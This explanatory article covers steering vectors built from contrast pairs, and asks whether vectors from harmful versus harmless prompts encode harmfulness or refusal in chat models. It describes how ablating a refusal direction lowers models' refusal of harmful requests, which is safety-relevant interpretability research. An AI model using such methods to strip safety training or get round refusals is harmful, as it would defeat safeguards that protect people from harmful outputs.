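# How the design of contrast pairs decides which concept a steering vector captures

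## What are steering vectors and contrast pairs?

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between its input and its output. Adding the vector to those activations while the model runs changes the model's behaviour without retraining. For example, steering vectors can make a model answer in German, flatter the user, or refuse requests it would otherwise have met. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) report in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that computing a vector takes less than five minutes on a single graphics processor.

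To get the vector, a researcher usually collects two sets of texts, one that shows a concept and one that does not. The model processes both, and the researcher subtracts the average activation on the second set from the average on the first. Two texts, or two sets of texts, chosen this way are called a contrast pair. Much of the research concerns refusal, where a chat model declines a request. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests and help with the rest, and researchers can use steering vectors to study what that training does inside the model.

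### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and represents every token by a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, an early test bed for steering, each vector has 1,600 entries (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*). A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer consists of attention, which moves information between token positions, and a small network called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position by itself (Akar, 2026, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*).

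Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that every token position has a running sum, the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$. Leaving out some technical details, the layer computes

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

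The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at position $i$ uses only that position and earlier ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Steering works because the plus signs add to the sum without replacing it, so whatever a researcher adds at one layer remains part of the input to every later layer.

Steering vectors rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction, so moving an activation along that direction strengthens the concept. Many experiments fit this hypothesis, but it may not hold for every concept. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) traces unreliable steering to behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly.

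Software wraps each request to a chat model in a chat template, which puts a marker before the request to open the user's turn and markers after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. Arditi and colleagues call the tokens after the request post-instruction tokens. At these positions the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its answer, so they are a natural place to look for a decision to refuse. Some works, including *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), read activations only at the last of these tokens. Templates differ between models, and in the Qwen and Gemma chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, the final token is a line break.

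### The arithmetic

Let $D_+$ be the texts that show the concept, $D_-$ the texts that do not, and $a(t)$ the activation on text $t$ at some chosen layer and token position. The difference of means, in the general form that Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, give, is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{t \in D_+} a(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{t \in D_-} a(t).$$

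The two sets need not match text by text or be the same size. Venhoff and colleagues had no ready-made opposites for behaviours such as backtracking in a chain of reasoning, so they subtracted the average over their whole dataset. Panickssery and colleagues used paired texts, taking the difference within each pair and averaging those differences. This gives the same vector as subtracting the average of the negative texts from the average of the positive ones. Pairing is useful when writing the texts, because the author can base each negative text on its positive one and keep the rest of the wording fixed.

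Suppose, for example, that each activation has only two numbers. The positive texts give (4, 6) and (6, 6), which average to (5, 6), and the negative texts give (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average to (2, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector, (3, 4).

To steer, one replaces the activation $x$ at the chosen layer by

$$x' = x + \alpha v,$$

where the strength $\alpha$ is a number that the researcher sets. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away. With $\alpha = 1$, the activation (2, 1) in the toy case becomes (5, 5). Strengths from different papers are hard to compare, because the vectors differ in length. Turner and colleagues report typical values below 15, while Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, vary the strength between −1.5 and 1.5.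 Some researchers first rescale $v$ to length 1, so that $\alpha$ alone fixes the size of the push. If the push is too large, the quality of the text suffers.

Researchers also choose the layer and the token positions. They commonly test the layers and settle on one near the middle of the model. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while Tan and colleagues add it only at the last position.

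Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction. With $\hat{r} = v / \lVert v \rVert$, the same direction at length 1, the formula is

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x.$$

Here $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is a single number, the amount of the direction that $x$ contains. In the toy case $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) contains 2 units of it, and ablation leaves (0.8, −0.6). Steering with a negative $\alpha$ instead shifts every activation by the same amount, even one that contained none of the direction. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while ablating it gives evidence on whether it is necessary.

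To compare two vectors $u$ and $v$, researchers use cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which ignores length and looks only at direction. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones; (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96. Intuitions from two dimensions mislead somewhat here. Two directions drawn at random in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3 between two steering vectors is already far from chance, though it leaves most of each vector unshared.

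A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that splits an activation into many features, constrained so that only a few are active at once. People can often interpret the individual features, so an SAE is useful for listing what an activation or a steering vector contains.

### Four kinds of contrast

Researchers who study refusal and similar behaviours mostly draw on four formats.

| Contrast | Positive side | Negative side |
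|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts | A request for a guide to cheating in online exams | A request for two benefits of going to college |
| Refusing and complying answers | A question about nuclear fission and fusion, followed by "I cannot help with that" | The same question, followed by an explanation |
| Answer letters | "Do you consent to this change?", with two options, ending in "(A)" for yes | The same question and options, ending in "(B)" for no |
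| Opposite system prompts | "Your responses should be impolite or harsh" | "Your responses should remain polite and respectful" |

The prompts in the first row come from the datasets of Arditi and colleagues. The researcher reads the model's activations before it has written anything, so any sign of refusal in them reflects what the model is about to do. The harmful requests come from benchmarks that test safety training, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so no harmful prompt is matched with a particular harmless one.

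In the second format, a completion contrast, the two sides share a request but have different answers. Wang and colleagues have a model write a refusal and an affirmative answer to the same harmless question, such as one about nuclear fusion. The model would normally answer such a question, so they instruct it to refuse. They then append each answer to the question and take the activation at the last token. Because the model can be instructed to produce the behaviour, this format works even for behaviours that no natural set of prompts would draw out.

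The multiple-choice example comes from Panickssery and colleagues, who wanted a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it. The question asks whether the model would accept being altered to use more slang. The two texts are identical up to the final letter, and the researcher reads the activation at that letter. Because a vector from such pairs might encode only the difference between "A" and "B", Tan and colleagues randomise which letter stands for the behaviour.

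A system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses opposite system prompts to obtain vectors for 240 character traits. For each trait, a language model writes five pairs of opposite instructions, and the model under study answers the same questions under both instructions in each pair. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers keep the trait only if at least ten pairs of answers differ by 50 points or more. They then average the activations over all the answer tokens.

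That last step can also be done in different ways. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a similar method and computes three versions of each vector: one from the average over the prompt, one from the last token of the prompt, and one from the average over the answer. Only the third version includes the words the model wrote.

### Where the recipes came from

Before today's language models, researchers working on word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector, found that they could do arithmetic with meanings. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Researchers found the first steering vectors for language models by gradient descent, which they had to run again for each vector. Turner and colleagues instead used a single pair of prompts. They ran GPT-2-XL and other models on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first at one layer,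 and added the difference to the activations on a new prompt. A continuation of "I hate you because" then became affectionate. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

One pair is little data, and Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used more in *Representation Engineering*, typically between 5 and 128 stimuli. They took the differences between paired activations and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points vary most. They called this direction the reading vector, because its dot product with a new activation gives a score for the concept. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which would remove what all the differences have in common. For what they called functions, such as honesty, Zou and colleagues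 reversed the sign of every other difference, which turns the common part into variation that the analysis can detect. They also observed that pairing gives better results when the two stimuli differ only in the target concept.

Panickssery and colleagues went back to plain averaging over hundreds of multiple-choice pairs and called the method contrastive activation addition. They tested it on seven behaviours of the Llama 2 chat models, including refusal. They argued that using many varied pairs reduces the noise that a single pair leaves in the vector. They also expected that changing only the answer letter would cancel confounds, which are properties other than the intended concept that differ between the two sides of a pair.

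In 2024 Arditi and colleagues applied the difference of means to refusal, contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. They found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding this direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

Averaging has since become the default. *Selective Steering* (2026) calls the difference of means the most established way to construct a steering vector, and *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) draws its prompts from the collections Arditi and colleagues used, with 128 training examples on each side as standard. Lu and colleagues found that their averaged vector and first principal component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models they examined. They still recommend the average, because the first principal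 component in another model is not guaranteed to match the concept a researcher wants.

All of these methods return a vector for any input texts, and the researcher decides what to call it. The requests about cheating and college differ in harmfulness, but also in subject, wording and whether the model is likely to refuse, and the vector could capture any of these differences. The prompt format also affects the result. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in distinct directions, although they steered about equally well. Tan and colleagues warn that in many cases an extracted vector may not correspond to the intended concept at all.

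## Why does the vector carry everything that differs between the two sides?

Given one assumption about how models build their activations, we can calculate how much of each difference between the two sides ends up in the vector.

### Activations as sums of features

The assumption is that an activation is roughly a sum. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, spell it out as part of the linear representation hypothesis: a model computes many features of its input, has one direction for each, and adds them together. Let $d_j$ be the direction of feature $j$, with length 1, and $f_j(t)$ the amount of that feature in text $t$. Then

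$$a(t) \approx b + \sum_j f_j(t)\, d_j,$$

where $b$ is a part common to all texts. A feature might track whether the text is in French, or whether it asks a question. On any one text, most of the amounts are zero.

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and $b$ drops out because it is the same on both sides. The steering vector is therefore

$$v \approx \sum_j \Delta_j\, d_j, \qquad \Delta_j = \bar f_j^{\,+} - \bar f_j^{\,-},$$

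where $\bar f_j^{\,+}$ and $\bar f_j^{\,-}$ are the average amounts of feature $j$ in the positive and negative texts. Every feature enters with a weight equal to the gap between its two averages. The intended concept is one term in the sum, and it need not be the largest.

The vector depends only on each feature's average on the two sides. A feature that varies widely from text to text contributes nothing if its average is the same on both sides, though with few texts, chance alone will leave some gap. A rare but strong feature can contribute as much as a common weak one. If a feature has a value of 20 in one of twenty positive texts and 0 everywhere else, it adds 1.0 to the vector, the same as a feature with a value of 1 in every positive text and 0 in every negative one. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) describe a similar problem in practice, where averages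 over contrast sets take in unrelated concepts and noise, and a few tokens dominate them.

### An invented example

Suppose a model has four relevant features, all perpendicular to one another, and a researcher subtracts the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. The numbers below are made up.

| Feature | Amount when present | Share of harmful prompts | Share of harmless prompts | Gap between averages | Cosine similarity with the vector |
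|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 2.0 | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | 0.53 |
| Refusal | 3.0 | 95% | 2% | 2.79 | 0.73 |
| Topic (crime) | 2.0 | 85% | 5% | 1.6 | 0.42 |
| Imperative form | 1.0 | 90% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.11 |

The model is about to refuse 95% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones, so the refusal gap is 3.0 × (0.95 − 0.02) = 2.79. Because the features are perpendicular, the length of the vector follows from Pythagoras:

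$$\lVert v \rVert = \sqrt{2.0^2 + 2.79^2 + 1.6^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 3.81.$$

Dividing each gap by 3.81 gives the cosine similarities. Their squares add up to 1, so each square is a share of the vector's squared length. Refusal accounts for about 54%, harmfulness for 28%, topic for 18% and imperative form for 1%.

Harmfulness is only the second-largest component of this vector, so "refusal vector" would be a better name than "harmfulness vector", though nearly half the squared length would still be something else. Steering would not show what the vector contains, since adding it would probably make the model refuse, as hoped, whatever the other components were. The mixture depends on the model as well as the prompts. If a second model had the same features but refused only 52% of the harmful prompts, the refusal gap would fall to 1.5 and harmfulness would become the largest component, with a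 cosine similarity of 0.67 to the vector.

A completion contrast on harmless questions uses the same questions on both sides, so harmfulness, topic and imperative form have equal averages and cancel out. If the refusing answers differ from the complying ones by 3.0 in refusal and 2.0 in apologetic style, the vector has length 3.61 and cosine similarities of 0.83 with refusal and 0.55 with apologetic style. This vector is purer than the first, but it includes apologetic style, a confound the first lacked. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.61, all of it due to their shared refusal component.

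### The same effect in real models

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted its instructions into five topic groups. One dataset kept the natural mix of topics, while another of the same size took about 90% of its examples from a single group. They computed each steering vector by subtracting the mean of all the concepts' average activations from the target concept's average activation.

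With the skewed data, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the topic direction reached 0.849. Topic therefore made up 72% of the vector's squared length, leaving little for the concept. The steering score, which combines expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component from the vector raised the score to 0.583, slightly above its original value. This recovery is good evidence for the additive picture because it shows that the vector still contained the concept, with the topic added to it.

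Real vectors also split into parts that people can name. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences between individual positive and negative activations. One of their contrasts compared answers to medical research questions with Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting "medical" vector split into cell-signalling vocabulary, discussion of treatments, discussion of research findings and descriptions of disease.

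A vector's components can also counteract each other. When Hiramatsu and colleagues contrasted unsafe exchanges with safe ones, some components concerned subjects such as hacking or disinformation, but others led the model to object that a request was illegal. Steering with the whole vector did not reliably make the models more compliant. A weak steering effect is therefore poor evidence that a vector lacks the intended concept, because another component may be cancelling that concept's effect.

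### What pairing does by itself

Many researchers write their texts in pairs, but averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting the overall averages, whichever positive text goes with which negative one. Subtracting within pairs therefore removes nothing that subtracting the averages would leave in. In the toy case from the previous section, the positive activations were (4, 6) and (6, 6) and the negative ones were (1, 2) and (3, 2). Pairing them in that order gives the differences (3, 4) and (3, 4), which average to (3, 4). If the negative texts swap partners, the differences become (1, 4) and (5, 4), which also average to (3, 4).

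Venhoff and colleagues used an unpaired variant, with the whole dataset as the negative side. If a share $p$ of the dataset shows the behaviour, the dataset average is $p$ times the positive average plus $1-p$ times the average of the rest. Subtracting it from the positive average leaves $(1-p)$ times the ordinary difference of means. The vector is therefore shorter but points in the same direction, and any confounds remain.

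The benefit of pairing comes from writing each negative text as an edit of its positive partner, which narrows the gaps $\Delta_j$ for length, subject and phrasing. If the edits share a bias, pairing does not remove it. Xenos and colleagues note that pairing can cancel features the two texts share but may leave systematic differences in topic, style, formatting or length.

Researchers can inspect the differences if they compute them pair by pair. Braun measures the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the overall steering vector. If the values are high and close together, the differences point in similar directions. But that shared direction may not represent the intended concept. If every positive text were ten words longer than its partner, the differences could all point in a direction that represents length.

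### What balancing can and cannot cancel

A matched pair keeps some property, such as topic, length or wording, the same on both sides. The most closely matched pairs differ in a single word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) describes such pairs built from 100 different subjects, for example "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Subtracting one side from the other cancels the chef and the grammar but leaves every difference in how the model represents "happy" and "sad", including any unrelated to emotion.

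Most concepts do not fit a template like this. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoLexSteer* that two sets of prompts often differ by accident in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing. They wanted vectors that replace one word with a related one, and they generated the pairs automatically as lists of clues. For "bank" and "treasury", both lists include "money" and "finance", and only the other clues differ, such as "teller" on one side and "bonds" on the other. The method discards any pair in which one list is more than two tokens longer than the other. This limits the effect of length but doesn't remove it, because one side could still be a token longer on average.

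The vector depends only on the average of each side, so individual pairs need not match. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. If the prompts for an age vector contrast a young woman with an old man, steering towards old age also changes the person's gender. Keeping the gender the same within each pair fixes this. So does adding an equal number of pairs that contrast a young man with an old woman, because the opposite gender differences then average out.

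Balancing cannot remove a property that always accompanies the concept. If the amount of some feature is $c$ times the amount of the concept in every possible text, then its gap is $c$ times the concept's gap, whichever texts the researcher picks. For refusal, balancing can remove apologetic style, because people can write blunt refusals and apologetic but helpful answers. But every refusal withholds what the user asked for and every helpful answer supplies it, so no selection of texts can separate refusing from withholding.

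In other cases the separation is possible in principle, but the model's outputs don't include the examples it requires. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model that had to say whether a second statement followed from a first or contradicted it. The model always answered that it followed. They built a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activation on failures from its average on successes. Success coincided almost perfectly with the label, so the vector carried the label. Applying the vector only to the contradictions raised accuracy on them to 100%. This gain doesn't show that the model's reasoning improved, because on questions the model had answered with 99.6% accuracy, the same vector lowered accuracy to 40.4% by making the model report contradictions where there were none.

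Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the successes and failures by class as one possible remedy. That requires both successes and failures in each class, but the unsteered model had recognised none of 4,957 contradictions, so that class had no successes.

Balancing the two sides can also remove the concept a researcher wants to capture. In the invented example, the completion contrast has no harmfulness component because both sides contain the same question. That makes it useful for finding a refusal vector but not for studying how the model represents harm. Matching harmful and harmless prompts very closely carries a milder form of the same risk. If the prompts are so alike that the model hardly distinguishes them, the difference in harmfulness shrinks along with the difference in topic. Some concepts are themselves topics, such as references to islands and words related to fishing in AxBench,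 and balancing the topic in those cases would leave little to steer with.

### The mean and the first principal component

Pairing does affect the first principal component of the differences, which Zou and colleagues used instead of the average. In the toy case with swapped partners, the differences are (1, 4) and (5, 4). Subtracting their average leaves (−2, 0) and (2, 0), so the first component is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the steering vector (3, 4). With the original partners, both differences are (3, 4), so nothing varies and there is no first component. Im and Li (2025) also point out, in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, that the method breaks down exactly when every pair has the same difference.

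Software therefore usually keeps the part that the differences share. One option in the steering library *EasySteer* (2025) subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, leaving half the difference and its negative. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) follows Zou and colleagues in reversing half of the differences, using 4,000 pairs. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the researchers then check which way it points and flip it if necessary. Zou and colleagues also rescale every difference to the same length so that a few extreme pairs don't dominate.

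When each difference appears in both directions, the first component is the direction $u$ of length 1 that maximises

$$(u \cdot v)^2 + u^{\top} C u,$$

where $v$ is the difference of means and $C$ is the covariance of the pair differences, a measure of how much the pairs disagree in each direction. If they disagree little, the first term wins and the component lies close to the mean. In the toy case with swapped partners, its cosine similarity with (3, 4) is now above 0.99.

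If the pairs disagree strongly, the second term dominates. Suppose that refusal differs by 3 in every pair, while topic differs by +5 in half of the pairs and by −5 in the other half. Topic cancels out in the mean, which contains only refusal. For the first principal component, the score is 9 along refusal and 25 along topic, so the component points entirely along topic. Letting a confound vary in both directions therefore helps when the researcher averages the differences, but can produce a topic vector when they use the first principal component. Li and colleagues found a distractor of this type in Gemma-2-2b, where the first principal component of the activations in the earliest layer mainly tracked word length. More generally, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that variance alone cannot capture much of the information that matters.

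Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using multiple-choice questions, and the mean did best on all seven. For refusal, the average probability of the desired answer was 87.5% with the mean and 64.5% with the first principal component. But their formula for the component does not reverse any differences, so they may have tested a weaker version than the one Zou and colleagues used for functions such as honesty. Xenos and colleagues tested a variant that keeps the common part, and it scored much closer to the mean. On Gemma-2-9B, the variant scored 0.44 on AxBench, against 0.48 for the mean, and 78.4 out of 100 on emotions, against 78.9.

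Im and Li also prove that the mean is optimal in one sense. Among all fixed vectors, the mean of the paired differences minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v \rVert^2,$$

the average squared distance between a shifted negative activation and its positive partner. This is a reason to prefer the mean for moving one set of activations onto another. It gives no assurance about the concept, because a vector that left out a confound would land further from the positive activations and score worse. Switching methods does not remove a confound on which all the pairs agree, either. When Yuan and Vlachos extracted their vector with principal component analysis, accuracy on the questions the model had been getting right still fell, to 44.2%.

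### Where the sum may fail

Real features need not be perpendicular. Li and colleagues cite findings of complicated arrangements, whereas earlier work on sparse autoencoders suggested that models would spread their features almost as far apart as possible. The sum still holds when features overlap, but the cosine similarities are harder to interpret. In the completion contrast above, suppose that the harmfulness direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the refusal direction and is perpendicular to apologetic style. The cosine similarity between the vector and the harmfulness direction is then 3.0 × 0.4 / 3.61, or 0.33, which is far above chance in a large model, even though the two sides do not differ in harmfulness. For the same reason, removing a confound from a vector also removes part of any concept whose direction overlaps with the confound's.

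Interaction between features is a more serious problem, because adding up their separate contributions then leaves something out. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences to complete. One describes a conference that runs from January to March, "the same time as between May 13 and", so the next word should be "July". The researchers varied the three months independently and split each activation exactly into an overall mean, a separate contribution from each month, and interaction terms for what the months contribute only together.

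In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the interaction term for the first two months sharply reduced accuracy around layers 15 to 17, and removing the term for all three months did the same from about layer 18. Removing other interaction terms made almost no difference, even though their structure was just as clear. In the later layers, the model did better than normal when the researchers kept only the overall mean and the three-way term, discarding everything the individual months contributed.

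Averaging can erase a concept that depends on two parts of a text together. Whether an answer flatters a user, for example, may depend on both the user's opinion and the answer. If a dataset has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users and contrasts left-wing answers with right-wing ones, each side contains as much agreement as disagreement, so agreement cancels and political content remains. To capture flattery, the researcher has to sort the same texts by whether the answer matches the user's opinion, which cancels the political content instead. The result is still one fixed direction, so if the model represents agreement differently for different opinions, the vector is an average of those representations and may fit none of them well.

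## Does a vector from harmful and harmless prompts encode harmfulness or refusal?

A vector from harmful and harmless prompts can encode either harmfulness or refusal, and which one dominates depends largely on the token at which the researcher reads the activations. The prompts alone cannot separate the two, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones.

### How selection shapes the standard refusal direction

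Arditi and colleagues took their harmful prompts from four safety benchmarks (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 and HarmBench) and their harmless ones from Alpaca. They used 128 prompts of each kind to compute the mean activations and another 32 of each for validation. They calculated a difference of means for each pairing of a layer with a template token after the request, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidate vectors.

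They tested each candidate on the validation prompts and chose the one with the strongest control over refusal among those whose ablation barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts. As a quick measure of refusal, they used the probability that an answer would begin with a token typical of refusals, such as the "I" in "I cannot".

The mixture of features in a candidate vector varies with the layer and token it comes from, so the candidate that best controls refusal probably has refusal as a large part of its mixture. "Refusal direction" is therefore a fair name for this vector, even though the contrast is between harmful and harmless prompts.

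Selecting among candidate vectors can't remove a confound that they all share. It also doesn't show how the chosen vector causes refusal, since a vector might do so by making the model treat the request as harmful. The search covered only the tokens after the request and left out the request's last token, where other researchers later found a different direction.

Researchers often reuse the whole procedure. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data splits and selection method, and describes the selected vector as a "tractable proxy" for the model's refusal direction.

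A little algebra separates the refusal in such a vector from the harmfulness. Sort the prompts by harmfulness and by the model's response, and let $\mu_{HR}$ be the average activation on harmful prompts that the model refuses and $\mu_{HA}$ the average on harmful prompts that it accepts. Let $\mu_{NA}$ be the average on harmless prompts that it accepts. If the model refuses every harmful prompt in the dataset and no harmless one, the steering vector is

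$$v = \mu_{HR} - \mu_{NA} = (\mu_{HR} - \mu_{HA}) + (\mu_{HA} - \mu_{NA}).$$

The left bracket compares harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it accepts, so it represents refusal. The right bracket compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, all of which the model accepts, so it represents harmfulness. If the model refuses only a share $p$ of the harmful prompts, the refusal part is multiplied by $p$ and the harmfulness part stays the same.

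Comparing the 128 harmful prompts with the 128 harmless ones gives only the combined effect of harmfulness and refusal. To measure each separately, a researcher needs prompts where one is present without the other, such as harmful requests that the model accepts.

### Prompts that separate harmfulness from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected such prompts for chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They sorted the requests into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. None used jailbreak wording, which is meant to get round a model's refusals.

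They noticed that chat models refuse harmful requests much less often without the template tokens that follow the request, which suggested that the decision to refuse often forms at those tokens. So they read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template. The model has processed the whole request by both tokens, so any difference between the two activations must come from what it computes in between.

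At each position, they treated the refused harmful prompts as one cluster and the accepted harmless prompts as another, since the model behaves as its developers intended on both groups. Then, at each layer, they checked which cluster was closer to the exceptions, which are the harmful prompts the model accepted and the harmless prompts it refused.

At the last token of the request, activations clustered by whether the prompt was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it. Harmful prompts that the model accepted were closer to the cluster of refused harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that it refused were closer to the cluster of accepted harmless prompts. At the last token of the template, activations clustered instead by whether the model would refuse.

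The same prompts can produce both patterns, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose each activation has two entries, the amount of harmfulness and the amount of refusal.

| Group | Last token of the request | Last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Accepted harmful | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Refused harmless | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Accepted harmless | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

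At the request token, the accepted harmful prompts are 1 unit from the refused harmful prompts and 4 units from the accepted harmless ones. At the template token, they are 4 units from the refused harmful prompts and 1 unit from the accepted harmless ones. Subtracting the accepted harmless average from the refused harmful average therefore gives a vector that is mostly harmfulness at the request token (4 units of harmfulness and 1 of refusal) and mostly refusal at the template token (1 unit of harmfulness and 4 of refusal), even though both vectors come from the same prompts.

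The activations at the template token might still group by harmfulness, with the exceptions being prompts the model misclassified, as the researchers acknowledge in a forum post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. A model that classifies a harmful request as harmless will accept it, and its activations will resemble those for harmless requests. The result at the request token is some evidence against this explanation, because the model classifies the same prompts correctly there. However, the classification could still change over the next few tokens.

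Zhao and colleagues also examined the neighbouring tokens, including all the template tokens after the request, but only the request's last token sorted both kinds of exception by harmfulness in every model. A finding this specific to one token calls for caution because in 71 of the 75 training runs in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the identity of the request's last token largely explained how strongly each prompt projected onto a harm direction read at that position.

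### Two directions from the same prompts

Zhao and colleagues compute their harmfulness direction as the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts at the last token of the request. They take the refusal direction from the last token of the template, and in their slides they label its two sides as accepted and refused prompts.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later study of both directions, divides them by token in the same way. It computes both vectors from the same 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The vectors therefore differ only because the researchers read the activations at different tokens. This makes the choice of token as much a part of designing a contrast as the choice of texts.

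In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions is only about 0.1, so each accounts for about 1% of the other's squared length. A detector that uses the refusal direction to recognise harmful prompts would therefore measure something almost unrelated to how the model represents harmfulness at the end of the request.

The low figure doesn't prove that the model has two separate concepts, though. The two vectors would also be nearly perpendicular if the model represented a single concept in one direction at the last word of a request and in another at a template token. Changing the activations and observing the model's behavior gives stronger evidence.

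Adding either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering doesn't settle the question. The refusal direction may trigger refusal directly while the harmfulness direction triggers it by making the request seem harmful, but the result fits equally well if both are refusal directions.

### The reply inversion test

To distinguish between these explanations, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the correct answer for a harmful request is affirmative. They follow each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding a direction while the model processes a harmless request should produce "Certainly" if the direction makes the model treat the request as harmful, and "No" if it only makes refusal language more likely.

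The slides work through one harmless and one harmful example.

| Request | Without steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Making a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Adding or subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about harm both ways. On the experiment's harmless prompts, adding it generally changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mainly carries surface features of refusals and doesn't reverse the model's judgement of harm.

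The evidence is better for the harmfulness direction than for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction passes this test and also makes the model decline ordinary requests. A vector that only favoured the word "Certainly" would pass the test too, but it would be unlikely to cause those refusals. A change in how the model judges the request would explain both results, and few other explanations fit.

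The refusal direction's result is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a common word in refusals. If the direction also contained some harmfulness, that component would push the answer towards "Certainly" while the refusal component pushed it towards "No", and the answer would still be "No" if the refusal component were stronger. The experiment shows that any harmfulness component is too weak to outweigh the refusal component, but it doesn't show that there is none. Swapping the answer words, so that "No" meant "yes, it could cause harm", would help to separate the two effects.

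A reader of the forum post raised a different objection, about how refusals were counted. In the ordinary steering experiment, the "refusal rate" counted replies with standard refusal phrases such as "Sorry", while in the inversion task it seemed to count answers of "No". But answering "No" to a question about harm is not refusing, since a model that refused would decline to answer. The reader argued that if adding the refusal direction mostly produced "No", it had not produced a real refusal, which might undermine the claim that this direction controls refusal.

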